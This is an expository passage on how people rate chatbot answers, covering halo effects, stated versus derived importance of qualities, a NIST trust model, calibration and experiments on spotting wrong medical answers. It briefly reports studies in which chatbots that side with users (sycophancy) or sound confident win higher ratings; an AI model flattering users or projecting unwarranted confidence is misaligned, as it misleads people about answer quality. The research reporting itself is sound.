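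Some people may be more willing than others to accept information from any source, including chatbots. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), participants received one personality profile from a standard questionnaire and another from a conversation with a chatbot. Those who thought the questionnaire's profile was accurate also tended to think the chatbot's was, with moderate correlations for neuroticism and agreeableness. Another possible explanation is that both profiles were more accurate for some people than for others.

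In Gaba and colleagues' study, non-binary participants trusted ChatGPT's performance more than women did, but not its morality. A general disposition to trust can't explain this difference, because it should have raised both ratings.

### Qualities that really occur together

Some ratings move together because the qualities themselves are connected. The son's answer is harmful because the dose is wrong, so anyone who noticed the mistake should rate it lower for both accuracy and safety. A company that improves its model may make it more accurate, clearer and safer at the same time. Average ratings for helpfulness, correctness and coherence all rose between the two HelpSteer collections, though the questions and annotators also changed.

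The near-perfect correlations between the seven voice models' averages fit this explanation. The researchers assigned people to models at random, so trusting people should have been spread fairly evenly, and the averages differed mainly because of the models. But an attractive voice could also have raised all of a model's ratings, and averaging doesn't remove an impression that most people share. With only seven models, a single very good or very bad one can also produce a high correlation.

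A much larger comparison shows that users see models as having partly separate strengths. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the US and UK each sent the same messages to two unnamed models and chose the better one on each of several qualities. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on all of them. But Mistral's Magistral Medium came second out of 28 for how smoothly it conversed, seventh for performance and reasoning, and twelfth for trust, ethics and safety.

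If ratings of accuracy and harmlessness are correlated because mistakes cause harm, the correlation should depend on the subject. It should be high for medicine, where a wrong answer can injure someone, and low for film history. It should disappear or reverse for requests such as how to make a poison, because accurate answers to these are more dangerous than wrong ones. The PT-LLM-8 can't test this because respondents use it to rate a chatbot's performance as a whole.

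Real connections between qualities also don't easily explain the correlation of 0.66 between ratings of accuracy and data security. Companies with accurate models may well protect personal data better, but users would have to know or assume this. A user who reasons that a careful company is probably careful about everything is guessing about a quality they can't see. The guess may be sensible, but it isn't independent evidence.

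### The halo effect

The *halo effect* is the tendency of one overall impression to influence ratings of separate qualities. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named it about a century ago, after noticing that superiors' ratings of their subordinates were suspiciously consistent. An early textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, cites his figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's ratings of intelligence correlated with those of leadership (0.58), character (0.64) and physique (0.51).

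Because one judge gave all the ratings, differences in generosity between judges can't explain these correlations. A real connection between intelligence and leadership might explain some of the correlation between their ratings, but it is hard to believe that intelligence and physique were so closely related among the cadets. A halo can also work in reverse, when one bad quality lowers the ratings of all the others. If the son's chatbot had insulted his mother, he might have doubted the dose as well.

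Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, wrote descriptions of people such as managers and babysitters, and varied how competent, benevolent and honest each person seemed. In the manager scenario, human participants rated each quality about 1.3 to 1.6 points higher when the description was designed to make it high. But their ratings of the three qualities correlated strongly with one another. Language models that read the same descriptions rated the qualities much more independently, so the wording of the descriptions probably didn't cause the correlations in the human ratings.

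That experiment is good evidence that people form a general impression of other people, but only indirect evidence about chatbots, since people who expect a capable babysitter to be kind may not expect the same of a capable program. Even so, ratings merged similarly in the AI questionnaires described earlier. People hardly distinguished benevolence from integrity or, in De Duro and colleagues' index, closeness from reliance.

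The HelpSteer2 ratings give slight evidence of a halo effect within individual answers. Annotators' agreement with one another was about 0.79 for both helpfulness and correctness, where 1 is perfect agreement. By a standard formula, an average of three such ratings has a reliability of about 0.92. If annotators' mistakes about helpfulness had been unrelated to their mistakes about correctness, the two averages would have been unlikely to correlate above 0.92. They correlated at 0.94, so annotators who overrated an answer's correctness probably tended to overrate its helpfulness too. However, the difference is small, and the formula treats all annotators as interchangeable.

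Cheng and colleagues' experiment on sycophancy comes closer to a direct test with users. When a chatbot took people's side, they rated its competence and its integrity higher by almost the same amount. Taking someone's side is no evidence of competence, so this looks like a halo effect, though some participants may instead have believed that the chatbot had understood their situation. A warm tone, which might also be expected to produce a halo effect, did not raise the ratings in this way.

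A good impression doesn't always raise every rating. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants whose assistant asked clarifying questions before answering felt better understood, were more satisfied and saw less need to double-check its answers, but their trust in it was not significantly higher. Zheng and colleagues likewise found that ratings of whether a chatbot's response was ethically appropriate were distinct from participants' emotional reactions to it.

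In *LLM or Human?* (2026), people who thought an AI had written a research summary rated it as significantly clearer (coefficient 0.590) and more comprehensive (0.481), but not significantly more trustworthy (0.443). The coefficients for comprehensiveness and trust are so close that the difference in significance is weak evidence that the two ratings behaved differently.

In a pilot study by Petrova and colleagues, 514 Americans each did six everyday tasks with six different models and gave 30 ratings of each experience. The researchers expected to find five factors, but the estimated correlation between task effectiveness and reasoning was 1.006. A true correlation can't exceed 1, so the ratings gave no basis for separating the two. Ratings of trust and safety were more distinct, although they still correlated with the rest.

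In the main study, participants declared a tie in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety but in only 10% on the overall winner. So in at least 55% of comparisons, they preferred one model overall but tied the two on trust, ethics and safety. A strong halo effect should have made the winner look better on everything. The researchers suggest that most conversations never raised an ethical or safety issue, so participants had nothing to compare. If so, participants declared a tie when they had no basis for judging, rather than choosing the model they preferred overall.

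The difference from the PT-LLM-8 may come from the answers available. Participants in the comparison could choose "tie", whereas people rating data security from 0 to 10 had to pick a number, and the easiest way to do so was to go by their general opinion. Scales with a "don't know" option might therefore produce lower correlations.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could separate most of these causes by writing the answers themselves. For example, they could write eight versions of the son's answer, covering every combination of a right or wrong dose, a clear or muddled explanation, and a polite or insulting closing sentence. Each participant would rate several versions for accuracy, harmlessness and explanation quality.

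In an experiment where every combination of qualities occurs equally often, the qualities are uncorrelated in the answers themselves. Comparing each person's ratings only with that person's other ratings would remove the effect of any general tendency to trust. To measure how much the wording of the questions makes ratings rise and fall together, researchers could give half the participants nearly identical questions and the rest varied questions on separate pages, then compare the groups.

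The insult would test for a halo effect. It has no bearing on whether 8 mg is the right dose, so people who rated the dose as less accurate when the answer ended rudely would be letting tone affect their judgement of accuracy. The explanation is a less useful test, because a clear reason is some evidence that a source knows the subject. A user who rates accuracy higher after reading one may be making a reasonable inference. Kim and colleagues found that reasons increased agreement with right and wrong answers alike, which could reflect such an inference, a halo effect or both.

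Another method is to collect the ratings in separate tasks. In *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019), crowdworkers judged short texts that computer systems had written from a set of facts. They saw the facts when they rated quality but not when they rated naturalness. A factual error couldn't easily lower the naturalness rating, because raters had nothing to check the text against. The researchers did this to keep the correlation between the two ratings as low as possible.

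Researchers could ask one group to judge whether the dose in a chatbot's answer seems right, with the explanation removed, and another to judge the explanation, with the dose blanked out. If the two groups' ratings still rose and fell together across many answers, the cause could not be a single person's overall impression. A halo effect could still come from something both groups saw, such as a polished layout, so the researchers would have to give every answer the same plain formatting.

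## What users say matters and what predicts their verdict

Even if ratings of different qualities rise and fall together, some may predict a user's overall rating better than others. Researchers can ask users how much each quality matters, which gives its *stated importance*. Or they can collect ratings of many answers and calculate how well the ratings of each quality predict the overall rating, which gives its *derived importance*.

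What users say matters can differ from what predicts their verdict, even when they are sincere. Suppose the son says accuracy matters most to him and then compares two answers that both seem correct. He has to choose on some other basis, perhaps how plainly each answer tells him what to do. After many such choices, an analyst would find that clarity predicts his preferences and accuracy doesn't, although he would have rejected any answer he thought was wrong.

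People also don't always know what influences them. Someone may think an answer is more accurate because it is long, and then give accuracy as the reason for preferring it. What people value also depends on the context. Someone who says she values safety may be thinking of medical advice, and has little reason to consider safety when a chatbot suggests a film.

### Eight qualities of a medical answer

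Huang, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, measured both what users say matters and what predicts their verdict. They first asked 191 Americans, each the main caregiver of a child, to rate how important eight qualities were in a medical chatbot's answer. Caregivers could give the same rating to at most three qualities, so they couldn't call everything very important.

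Each caregiver then read six answers from GPT-4o about children's infections, two for each of three questions. The researchers had told GPT-4o to answer in different styles (brief, formal, evidence-based or empathetic). Caregivers rated their satisfaction with each of the eight qualities, and with the answer overall, from 1 to 5. This produced 1,146 sets of ratings.

| Quality | Stated importance | Odds ratio for overall satisfaction | 95% confidence interval |
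|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Middle | 2.53 | 1.95–3.27 |
| Thoroughness (depth of detail) | Middle | 2.15 | 1.69–2.73 |
| Accuracy | Highest | 1.81 | 1.38–2.36 |
| Readability and style | Low | 1.75 | 1.43–2.13 |
| Credibility | Highest | 1.52 | 1.19–1.94 |
| Empathy and warmth | Lowest | 1.48 | 1.27–1.72 |
| Clarity | Middle | 1.45 | 1.14–1.86 |
| Comprehensiveness (breadth) | Middle | 1.05 | 0.82–1.33 |

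Over 80% of caregivers rated the importance of accuracy and credibility as high or very high, compared with roughly 50% to 70% for the qualities in the middle group. Nearly half rated the importance of empathy as low or very low. But satisfaction was most strongly linked to usefulness and thoroughness, and it was about as strongly linked to readability as to accuracy.

An *odds ratio* compares the odds of an outcome in two situations. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If a caregiver has a 50% chance of giving an answer the top satisfaction rating, the odds are 1. If she rates its usefulness one point higher and the other seven qualities the same, the odds become 2.53, which is a probability of 2.53/3.53, or about 72%. The top rating is then about 1.4 times as likely, not 2.53 times. One more point for accuracy instead of usefulness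 would raise the probability from 50% to about 64%. An odds ratio of 1, close to the figure for comprehensiveness, would mean no link.

Caregivers' comments suggest why breadth added so little. Their most common complaint was that answers were too long or slow to get to the point (120 of 415 negative comments), but nearly as many said answers lacked detail (116). One caregiver said a short answer "seemed like the Temu answer to an Amazon question". Huang and colleagues found that people who wanted more detail were often missing something specific, such as when to see a doctor, where the information came from or why the chatbot recommended something. The analysis may also have attributed some of comprehensiveness's influence to thoroughness, because the two overlap.

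### Why trust and harm are missing from the list

Huang and colleagues started with more than 20 qualities from earlier research. They dropped those that require medical expertise to judge, including how harmful an answer might be and whether it follows clinical guidelines. They also dropped those that nobody can judge from one session, such as whether a chatbot answers similar questions consistently.

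Lay people often can't recognise a harmful answer, as the son's case shows, or an inaccurate one. Huang and colleagues still kept accuracy by defining it as *perceived* correctness, and they could have asked about perceived harmlessness in the same way. Because they didn't, the results can't show whether perceived harmlessness affects the overall verdict.

In a pilot with 40 caregivers, some of the remaining ratings were so closely related that a statistical model could hardly separate their effects. The researchers measured this with the *variance inflation factor*:

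variance inflation factor = 1 / (1 − R²)

The researchers looked for ratings with a variance inflation factor above 5, which means that the other ratings together predict more than 80% of the variation in that rating. They merged trust with credibility because both concerned whether an answer seems believable, and they merged formatting with readability.

Merging trust with credibility is statistically reasonable, but the merged item is a rating of how "believable and trustworthy" an answer appears, so it measures perceived trustworthiness rather than trust.

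### Do users care less about accuracy than they say?

Accuracy ranked near the top when caregivers stated what mattered to them, and third when the researchers calculated what predicted satisfaction. The study gives only weak evidence that people care less about accuracy than they say.

Accuracy may not rank below usefulness. Their confidence intervals overlap, though that alone doesn't rule out a difference. The odds ratio for usefulness is 1.40 times the one for accuracy. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from about 0.96 to 2.03, so the two could be equally important. There is stronger evidence that usefulness predicts satisfaction better than credibility does, because their intervals don't overlap.

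The analysis also measures what each quality adds when the other seven stay the same. If a caregiver notices that an answer gives the wrong advice, she will probably lower her ratings of its accuracy, credibility and usefulness together, so the estimate for accuracy will include only part of the effect on her satisfaction. Accuracy and credibility are also closely related, so their separate estimates may reflect a shared effect. A one-point gain in both would multiply the odds of a higher satisfaction rating by 2.75 (1.81 × 1.52), slightly more than a one-point gain in usefulness would.

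Accuracy ratings also varied little, so they can't explain much of the variation in satisfaction. Caregivers mostly rated accuracy highly and agreed about it more than about any other quality, with an average agreement of 0.64 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Huang and colleagues planted no errors in the answers, so the study can't show how caregivers would have reacted to an obvious mistake.

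Huang and colleagues measured satisfaction rather than trust. If they had asked whether caregivers would act on each answer, accuracy might have mattered more.

Finally, each caregiver gave all their ratings one after another, so a halo effect is possible. Every question also asked how satisfied they were, either with one quality or overall. Usefulness may have come first partly because being satisfied with an answer's usefulness is almost the same as being satisfied with the answer.

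Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, avoided this last problem by using a separate judge of accuracy. They analysed 115,396 votes from Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. An AI model scored each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10. The researchers then estimated how accuracy affected votes when answers had the same length, formatting and other measured features.

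Accuracy had the largest effect of any feature, mainly because people rejected very inaccurate answers. They preferred an answer that scored 7 for accuracy to one that scored 3 about 73% of the time, but preferred a perfect answer to one that scored 7 only 57% of the time. Making an answer one standard deviation longer had about as much effect as raising its accuracy from 7 to perfect, with people preferring the longer answer 60% of the time.

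So people do care about accuracy, at least when an answer is bad enough. The small advantage of a perfect answer over a fairly good one could mean that voters don't mind small errors or don't notice them. Fradkin and colleagues can't tell which, because they don't know how accurate voters thought the answers were. The AI judge also made mistakes. When the researchers sorted scores into low, middle and high, a second AI judge agreed with the first on an estimated 81% of answers.

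Their model estimates that 16% of users put no weight on accuracy, but it assumes that nobody prefers inaccurate answers. Without that assumption, the votes fit equally well with 10% of users mildly preferring inaccurate answers. Neither figure identifies a group of people who don't care about the truth, because the researchers treated every vote as if it came from a different person. The variation could also come from the same people caring more about accuracy on some questions than on others.

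### Empathy and disclaimers divide people

Caregivers agreed less about empathy (agreement of 0.38) than about any other quality, and they gave it the lowest average rating (3.77 out of 5). Of the 443 positive comments, 118 praised an answer's warm or natural tone. Of the 415 negative comments, 77 called an answer cold and 37 called it too empathetic.

Some caregivers found warmth reassuring when they were worried about a child. Others wanted it only when the question wasn't urgent, and 18 rejected any show of empathy from an AI. One critic said they didn't want a chatbot "sounding more like a friend at a kitchen table" in an emergency. Several thought the sympathy was fake, and for some it made the medical information less believable.

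Caregivers rated how satisfied they were with an answer's empathy, not how much empathy it showed, so the odds ratio of 1.48 for empathy doesn't mean that warmer answers are more satisfying. A caregiver who dislikes sympathetic chatbots could give a warm answer a 2 and a neutral one a 5. The result shows that people are more satisfied when the tone suits them, which is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' finding that a warm tone had no significant effect on average.

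Caregivers' reactions to disclaimers depended on the risk. They often welcomed advice to consult a professional when an answer covered doses, treatments or serious symptoms, and some called it responsible. When the question was about basic facts, the same advice could seem patronising or suggest that the chatbot had little to offer. One caregiver said that routine disclaimers "reduce confidence in the advice". Going by these reactions, the son would probably welcome the reminder to check with his mother's doctor.

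Huang and colleagues conclude that disclaimers increased trust in risky situations and reduced confidence in other situations. But they didn't compare the same answers with and without disclaimers, and their evidence comes from only 23 comments that praised a disclaimer and 18 that complained about one.

### Stated preferences in live conversations

An older and larger project, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), let people choose what to talk about. Its 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries. In late 2023, they rated how important various qualities were in an AI model, then held up to seven conversations each, though most held six. Each conversation could be about anything, about the participant's values or about something controversial.

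Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and participants rated every answer from 1 to 100. After the conversation, they rated how well their favourite answer had done on seven qualities and how much each quality had influenced their choice. The models are now obsolete, but few other datasets include general priorities, ratings and reasons from the same people.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed the ratings from 1,396 of these people. Their averages were:

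| Quality | Stated importance (0–100) | How well the favourite answer did (1–100) | Importance as a reason for choosing it (1–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 89.6 | 81.6 | 82.6 |
| Factuality | 88.7 | 79.2 | 79.4 |
| Fluency | 86.8 | 84.4 | 82.6 |
| Safety | 80.5 | 85.1 | 72.1 |
| Diversity of viewpoints | 76.0 | 68.8 | 66.0 |
| Creativity | 69.8 | 63.7 | 62.1 |
| Reflecting the user's values | 54.2 | 74.2 | 67.0 |

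Participants rated their favourite answers highest for safety but said safety was only moderately important in choosing them. They may well have thought the other answers were safe too, in which case safety couldn't help them choose. Values came last in the survey but ahead of creativity and diversity as a reason for choosing an answer. This could be because the researchers had asked for conversations about values and controversies, and participants could mark a quality as not applicable.

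Kirk and colleagues found that what people said mattered to them correlated only weakly with how they later rated their favourite answers and explained their choices. Ratings of factuality, fluency and helpfulness were strongly related to one another. People who rated their favourite answers highly on one of these qualities also tended to call it an important reason for their choice, though this link was much weaker for safety.

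Kirk and colleagues suggest several explanations. People may find it hard to state their preferences in the abstract, or may say what they think researchers want to hear. They may also care about safety but never raise a topic where it matters, or consider none of the answers safe. The ratings don't show which explanation is right, especially because participants rated the seven qualities only for their favourite answer.

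Chen and colleagues compared the features of answers to the same message, adjusting for which model wrote each one. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.6 points higher, while refusals and phrases such as "as an AI" lowered scores. Yet the survey had no item about length or refusals. The preference for length may not extend to much longer answers, because Kirk and colleagues had asked most models for about 50 words.

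Longer answers also seemed more factual to participants. Chen and colleagues counted the figures and names in each answer as a rough measure of its factual content, but this count had almost no separate link with how factual the answer seemed. So someone could sincerely say she chose an answer for its facts when its length had helped make it seem factual.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether people who gave a quality higher priority also rewarded it more in their ratings. They found no clear sign of this when they measured qualities by counting features of the text, such as cautious phrases as a measure of safety. They did find a link when they instead used other participants' opinions of each model. For example, people who gave creativity a relatively high priority tended to give higher ratings to models that others found creative. This link disappeared when the researchers paired each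 priority with a different quality.

People's stated priorities matched their ratings to some extent, which is good evidence against dismissing those priorities as insincere. But they matched only when the researchers measured qualities as people perceive them. The priorities did little to predict how people would respond to specific features. Whether someone had asked for shorter or longer answers in earlier conversations was a better predictor of how much they would reward length.

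### The reasons annotators write down

Researchers can also ask people to explain each choice in their own words. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40,476 comparisons of two AI answers from more than 6,400 paid annotators, who said which answer was better and explained why in one or two sentences. The researchers then searched the explanations for words associated with different qualities.

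| Quality | Explanations with a related word |
|---|---|
| Coherence | 49.5% |
| Correctness | 49.4% |
| Length and detail | 31.2% |
| Helpfulness | 16.5% |
| Complexity | 9.2% |

Correctness came up more often for science and mathematics (62.4%) and programming (55.1%). Annotators on these tasks needed a relevant degree or work experience, so they may have been better at noticing mistakes. Correctness may also matter more for these tasks than for a request for a story.

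These figures are a poor guide to what ordinary users value, because Wang and colleagues told the annotators to prioritize helpfulness, then correctness, then coherence, and to consider length only to break ties. Nearly a third of the explanations still included a word about length or detail, but some of these words, such as "thorough", can also describe a more complete answer. The words counted as referring to correctness were also broad, and included "missing" and "informative". Harmlessness was unlikely to come up, because the researchers had removed potentially unsafe material.

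Annotators may still have judged by helpfulness, their first priority, despite its low figure. They had to begin by stating which response was better, and could then give a specific reason without using the word "helpful". How often people mention a quality also depends partly on how much they write. In an earlier collection, where explanations were more than twice as long, 39.2% included a word related to helpfulness.

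### Trust as a weighted sum

Stanton and Jensen (2021) proposed calculating trust by weighting each quality by how much it matters and adding up the results. Their model, published in *Trust and Artificial Intelligence*, a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers nine characteristics: accuracy, reliability, resiliency, objectivity, security, explainability, safety, accountability and privacy.

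Each characteristic has a *pertinence*, meaning how much it matters in the situation, and a *sufficiency*, meaning how good its level seems given the risk. The user first rates how much each characteristic matters from 1 to 10. The calculation is then:

pertinence = importance of the characteristic / total importance of all nine

sufficiency = measured level of the characteristic / risk

perceived technical trustworthiness = sum of (pertinence × sufficiency) over all nine

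trust = user's trust potential × user experience × perceived technical trustworthiness

*Trust potential* is the user's general readiness to trust AI, and *user experience* covers how easy and pleasant the system is to use. Both run from 0 to 1.

Stanton and Jensen give the example of a doctor who uses a diagnostic system in critical care and a student who uses a music app. Both systems are 90% accurate, but the risk is 10 out of 10 for the doctor and 2 for the student. Dividing accuracy by risk gives a sufficiency of 0.09 for the doctor and 0.45 for the student. Adding up all nine characteristics gives about 0.07 for the diagnostic system and 0.29 for the music app, even though the diagnostic system is at least as good on every one. Users have reason to demand more when the stakes are higher.

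But dividing by risk lowers perceived trustworthiness too much. When the risk is 10, even a flawless system has a sufficiency of 1/10 on everything, so its perceived technical trustworthiness can't exceed 0.1. The son would have to distrust a chatbot even if he knew it was always right about doses. Mayer and colleagues avoid this problem by treating trust and perceived risk as separate things that a person weighs against each other.

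Some newer evidence supports the model's general idea. In Fradkin and colleagues' analysis, the importance of accuracy depended on the question, as pertinence would predict. Accuracy mattered less for questions where people preferred long, heavily formatted answers. Huang and colleagues found that caregivers differed in how readily they expressed satisfaction. Among caregivers who gave the same eight ratings, one who was a standard deviation more generous than average had about twice the odds of giving a higher overall rating. A general readiness to trust could work in a similar way.

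Several findings count against details of the model. It weights each quality by how important people say it is, but caregivers' stated priorities did not reliably show which ratings predicted their satisfaction. Researchers would do better to estimate the weights from people's verdicts, although separate weights are hard to estimate when ratings rise and fall together.

A fixed weight also implies that each point of accuracy matters equally, but in the Arena votes, losing a point between 7 and 3 reduced an answer's support about two and a half times as much as losing a point between 10 and 7. Adding ratings together also lets strengths make up for a fatal weakness, as averaging harmlessness with other ratings does.

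The model also treats user experience and technical trustworthiness as independent, but the PRISM ratings suggest they aren't, since longer answers seemed more factual to users. Changing how an answer is presented could therefore make it seem more accurate as well as more enjoyable.

None of these studies tests the model properly, because they measured satisfaction or preference rather than trust. Stanton and Jensen offered the equations only as an illustration and listed open questions about how to measure almost every part. NIST withdrew the draft in January 2023 without giving a reason and now keeps its web page about the model for historical purposes.

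## Whether trusted answers are more often right

Ratings help users decide which answers to act on only if right answers tend to get higher ratings than wrong ones. Researchers test this by comparing users' judgements with an outside standard, such as an answer key or a doctor's verdict.

### Calibration and discrimination

A person can be good at *calibration* (matching trust to how often answers are right) but poor at *discrimination* (rating right answers higher than wrong ones), or the reverse. Suppose a chatbot gets six of ten questions right, and Maya and Tom estimate how likely each answer is to be correct.

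| Person | Estimate for each of the six right answers | Estimate for each of the four wrong answers | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Tom | 95% | 85% | 91% |

Maya's calibration is perfect, since she expects 60% of the answers to be right and 60% are. But her estimates don't help her identify the four wrong answers, whatever threshold she sets for acting on an answer. Tom's discrimination is perfect, because he gives every right answer a higher estimate than every wrong one, but he overestimates the chatbot's accuracy by 31 percentage points. If he acts on any answer he thinks is at least 80% likely to be right, he will act on all four wrong ones. He could avoid this by raising his threshold to 90%.

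One measure of poor calibration is the *expected calibration error*. Researchers sort answers into groups with similar estimates and calculate

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of all answers in the group × gap between the average estimate and the share that are right)

Tom's error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37, and Maya's is 0. Tom's error is larger than his overestimate of 0.31 because his slight doubt about the right answers also counts as error.

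Researchers often measure discrimination with the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half. Tom's AUC is 1, because the right answer gets the higher estimate in all 24 possible pairs. Maya's is 0.5, the same as guessing.

Users can trust a system too much or too little. Jaidka and Cai use the established terms *misuse*, for trusting a system in situations it can't handle, and *disuse*, for abandoning one that would have helped.

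### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik's *lens model* helps explain why people can be poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. In this model, people use cues to judge a quality they can't observe directly, such as correctness. A cue improves their judgement only if it correlates with that quality and they use it.

If users judge an answer by a single cue, and nothing else links their judgement to correctness, then

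correlation between judgement and correctness = validity × use

*Validity* is the correlation between a cue and correctness, and *use* is the correlation between the cue and the user's judgement. If polished prose had a validity of 0.05 and a use of 0.60, users' judgements would have a correlation of only 0.03 with correctness. A cue with a validity of 0.50 that users mostly overlook (a use of 0.10) would give a correlation of only 0.05. If users relied on that cue as heavily as on polished prose, the correlation would be 0.30.

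Users normally see several cues at once and may know something about the subject. The full equation allows for both:

r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Here *r* is the correlation between the user's judgements and correctness. *Rₑ* measures how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts correctness, and *Rₛ* measures how well a weighted sum of the same cues predicts the user's judgements. *G* is the correlation between the two sums, so it is high when users give most weight to the cues that best predict correctness. *C* measures any match between judgement and correctness that the cues don't explain, such as when a pharmacist already knows the right dose.

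For example, if Rₑ is 0.4, Rₛ is 0.8, G is 0.5 and C is 0.1, the first part of the equation is 0.16 and the second about 0.055, so *r* is about 0.21. Teaching the user to weight the cues perfectly would raise G to 1 and *r* to about 0.37. But if the cues had no connection with correctness, Rₑ would be 0, and *r* would be 0.06 however well the user weighted them. Advice about which cues to look for therefore helps only if those cues are connected with correctness.

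### One answer each

In June 2025, Warren and colleagues tested whether 5,151 American adults who used AI at least once a month could distinguish correct chatbot answers from incorrect ones. Each participant spent at least 30 seconds looking at a screenshot of one question and a chatbot's answer. The researchers randomly assigned each person a topic and either a correct or an incorrect answer.

| Question | Correct answer | Incorrect answer |
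|---|---|---|
| How to care for a snake plant | Water sparingly and keep out of direct sun | Water every day and keep in direct sun |
| Acceleration of a 2 kg block pushed with a force of 4 newtons | 2 metres per second squared | 8 metres per second squared |
| Dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug | Start with 100 mg twice a day | Start with 500 mg twice a day |

Both versions of the medical answer end with sensible advice to consult a professional. The incorrect one closely resembles the son's answer because it gives a plausible but excessive dose before that advice.

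Participants rated the answer's accuracy, their trust in the chatbot's responses and their overall impression of the chatbot, each from 1 to 5. The researchers then told them whether the answer was right and asked them to rate their trust and overall impression again.

Before participants learned the truth, correct answers scored 3.78 for accuracy and incorrect ones 3.63. The size of such a gap, Cohen's *d*, can be converted into the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer outscores a randomly chosen incorrect one. If both sets of ratings follow bell curves with the same spread, that chance is

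chance = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The √2 is there because the difference between two independent ratings varies more than either rating does.

| Rating | Cohen's *d* | Chance that the correct answer scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, before the truth | 0.16 | 55% |
| Trust, before the truth | 0.08 | 52% |
| Overall impression, before the truth | 0.12 | 53% |
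| Trust, after the truth | 1.94 | 91% |
| Overall impression, after the truth | 2.40 | 95% |

Before participants learned which answers were correct, their ratings were only slightly better than a coin toss at separating right answers from wrong ones. Correct answers got higher ratings, and with so many participants the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is too small to help a user much.

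Participants gave the later ratings after the researchers had told them which answers were right. These ratings show that people care a great deal about correctness once they know about it, but they don't measure whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones. The main problem in this experiment was that people couldn't spot the errors themselves.

Trust may have differed less than perceived accuracy because the trust question was about the chatbot's responses in general. A mistake in one answer is weak evidence of mistakes in the others, so a participant who suspected a mistake could reasonably lower her accuracy rating more than her trust rating.

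Participants didn't seem to realise how little information they had for judging the chatbot's accuracy. When asked whether it gave them enough, they gave an average rating of 3.44 for correct answers and 3.37 for incorrect ones, both above the scale's midpoint.

Among participants who saw an indication of the chatbot's confidence, the gap in perceived accuracy between right and wrong answers did not differ significantly by topic, even though the error in the physics answer should have been easier to notice than the wrong dose. The physics answer misstated Newton's second law as acceleration equals mass times force, which anyone who remembered the formula from school could have caught.

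The same participants' trust rose by 0.45 points when the answer turned out to be right and fell by 1.42 when it turned out to be wrong. Many had probably assumed the answer was right, so they learned little from the confirmation.

### Confidence labels and source icons

One group in the experiment saw only the answer, and the other five also saw some sign of its reliability. Three of these groups saw the chatbot's confidence as a text label, a speech bubble or a percentage (85% or 30%). The fourth saw source icons, and the fifth saw source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt.

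The researchers assigned high and low confidence labels without regard to whether the answers were right, so the labels were unrelated to actual accuracy. People still rated answers labeled high confidence as more accurate (3.77) than those labeled low confidence (3.62). The labels therefore affected perceived accuracy about as much as whether the answer was right.

Even perfectly accurate labels might not have helped much. The gap of 0.15 points corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08 between the label and perceived accuracy. According to the single-cue formula, a label with a validity of 1 would add only 1 × 0.08 to the correlation between perceived accuracy and correctness. People would probably give labels more weight after seeing them be right many times, but each participant saw only one label.

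Source icons had the highest average accuracy rating (3.79) and confidence percentages one of the lowest (3.66), but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. People trusted the chatbot slightly more with source icons or text labels than with percentages (*d* ≈ 0.16 and 0.13, respectively). Comparing icons with percentages isn't quite fair, because half the percentages expressed low confidence and none of the plain source icons did.

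After participants learned whether the answer was right, the kind of indicator they had seen no longer detectably affected their trust. But trust fell further after high-confidence labels than after low-confidence ones (0.57 points versus 0.41, averaged over right and wrong answers). Warren and colleagues take this as a warning about confident mistakes, though some of the extra fall may have occurred because the high-confidence labels had raised trust beforehand.

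### Medical errors that people noticed

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, found that people were much better at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones. They surveyed 115 people, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, about 15 short exchanges with a medical chatbot, three for each of five problems: chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child with a high fever. Ten of the 15 answers were accurate.

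Participants rated inaccurate advice 2.0 points lower for trust on a seven-point scale. On average, 75% of them agreed that an accurate answer was accurate, while 23% agreed that an inaccurate one was. Their willingness to follow the advice averaged 5.1 for accurate answers and 3.1 for inaccurate ones. Given the spread of these ratings, the standardized difference (*d*) is about 1.3, so a randomly chosen accurate answer would be rated higher than a randomly chosen inaccurate one about 83% of the time.

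Participants recognised some errors more easily than others. One answer told the user to ignore heartburn because it was never dangerous, and 11% of participants thought this was accurate. Another attributed a headache with disturbed vision to eye strain or dehydration, and 36% thought that was accurate.

The study also used an AI to write eight of the answers in a confident tone and seven in a tentative one, but participants gave the two groups almost the same average rating for how confident they sounded (4.9 and 5.0). These ratings differed much more between accurate answers, which averaged 5.4, and inaccurate ones, which averaged 4.0. Every accurate answer scored higher than every inaccurate one. This may be a halo effect, in which participants heard confidence in advice they agreed with. The accurate answers may also have been more definite about what to do.

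Denecke and Gabarron conclude that tone had little influence. But they did not check beforehand that the tentative answers sounded tentative, so their study is weak evidence on this point and doesn't outweigh the experiments in which assertive wording hid mistakes.

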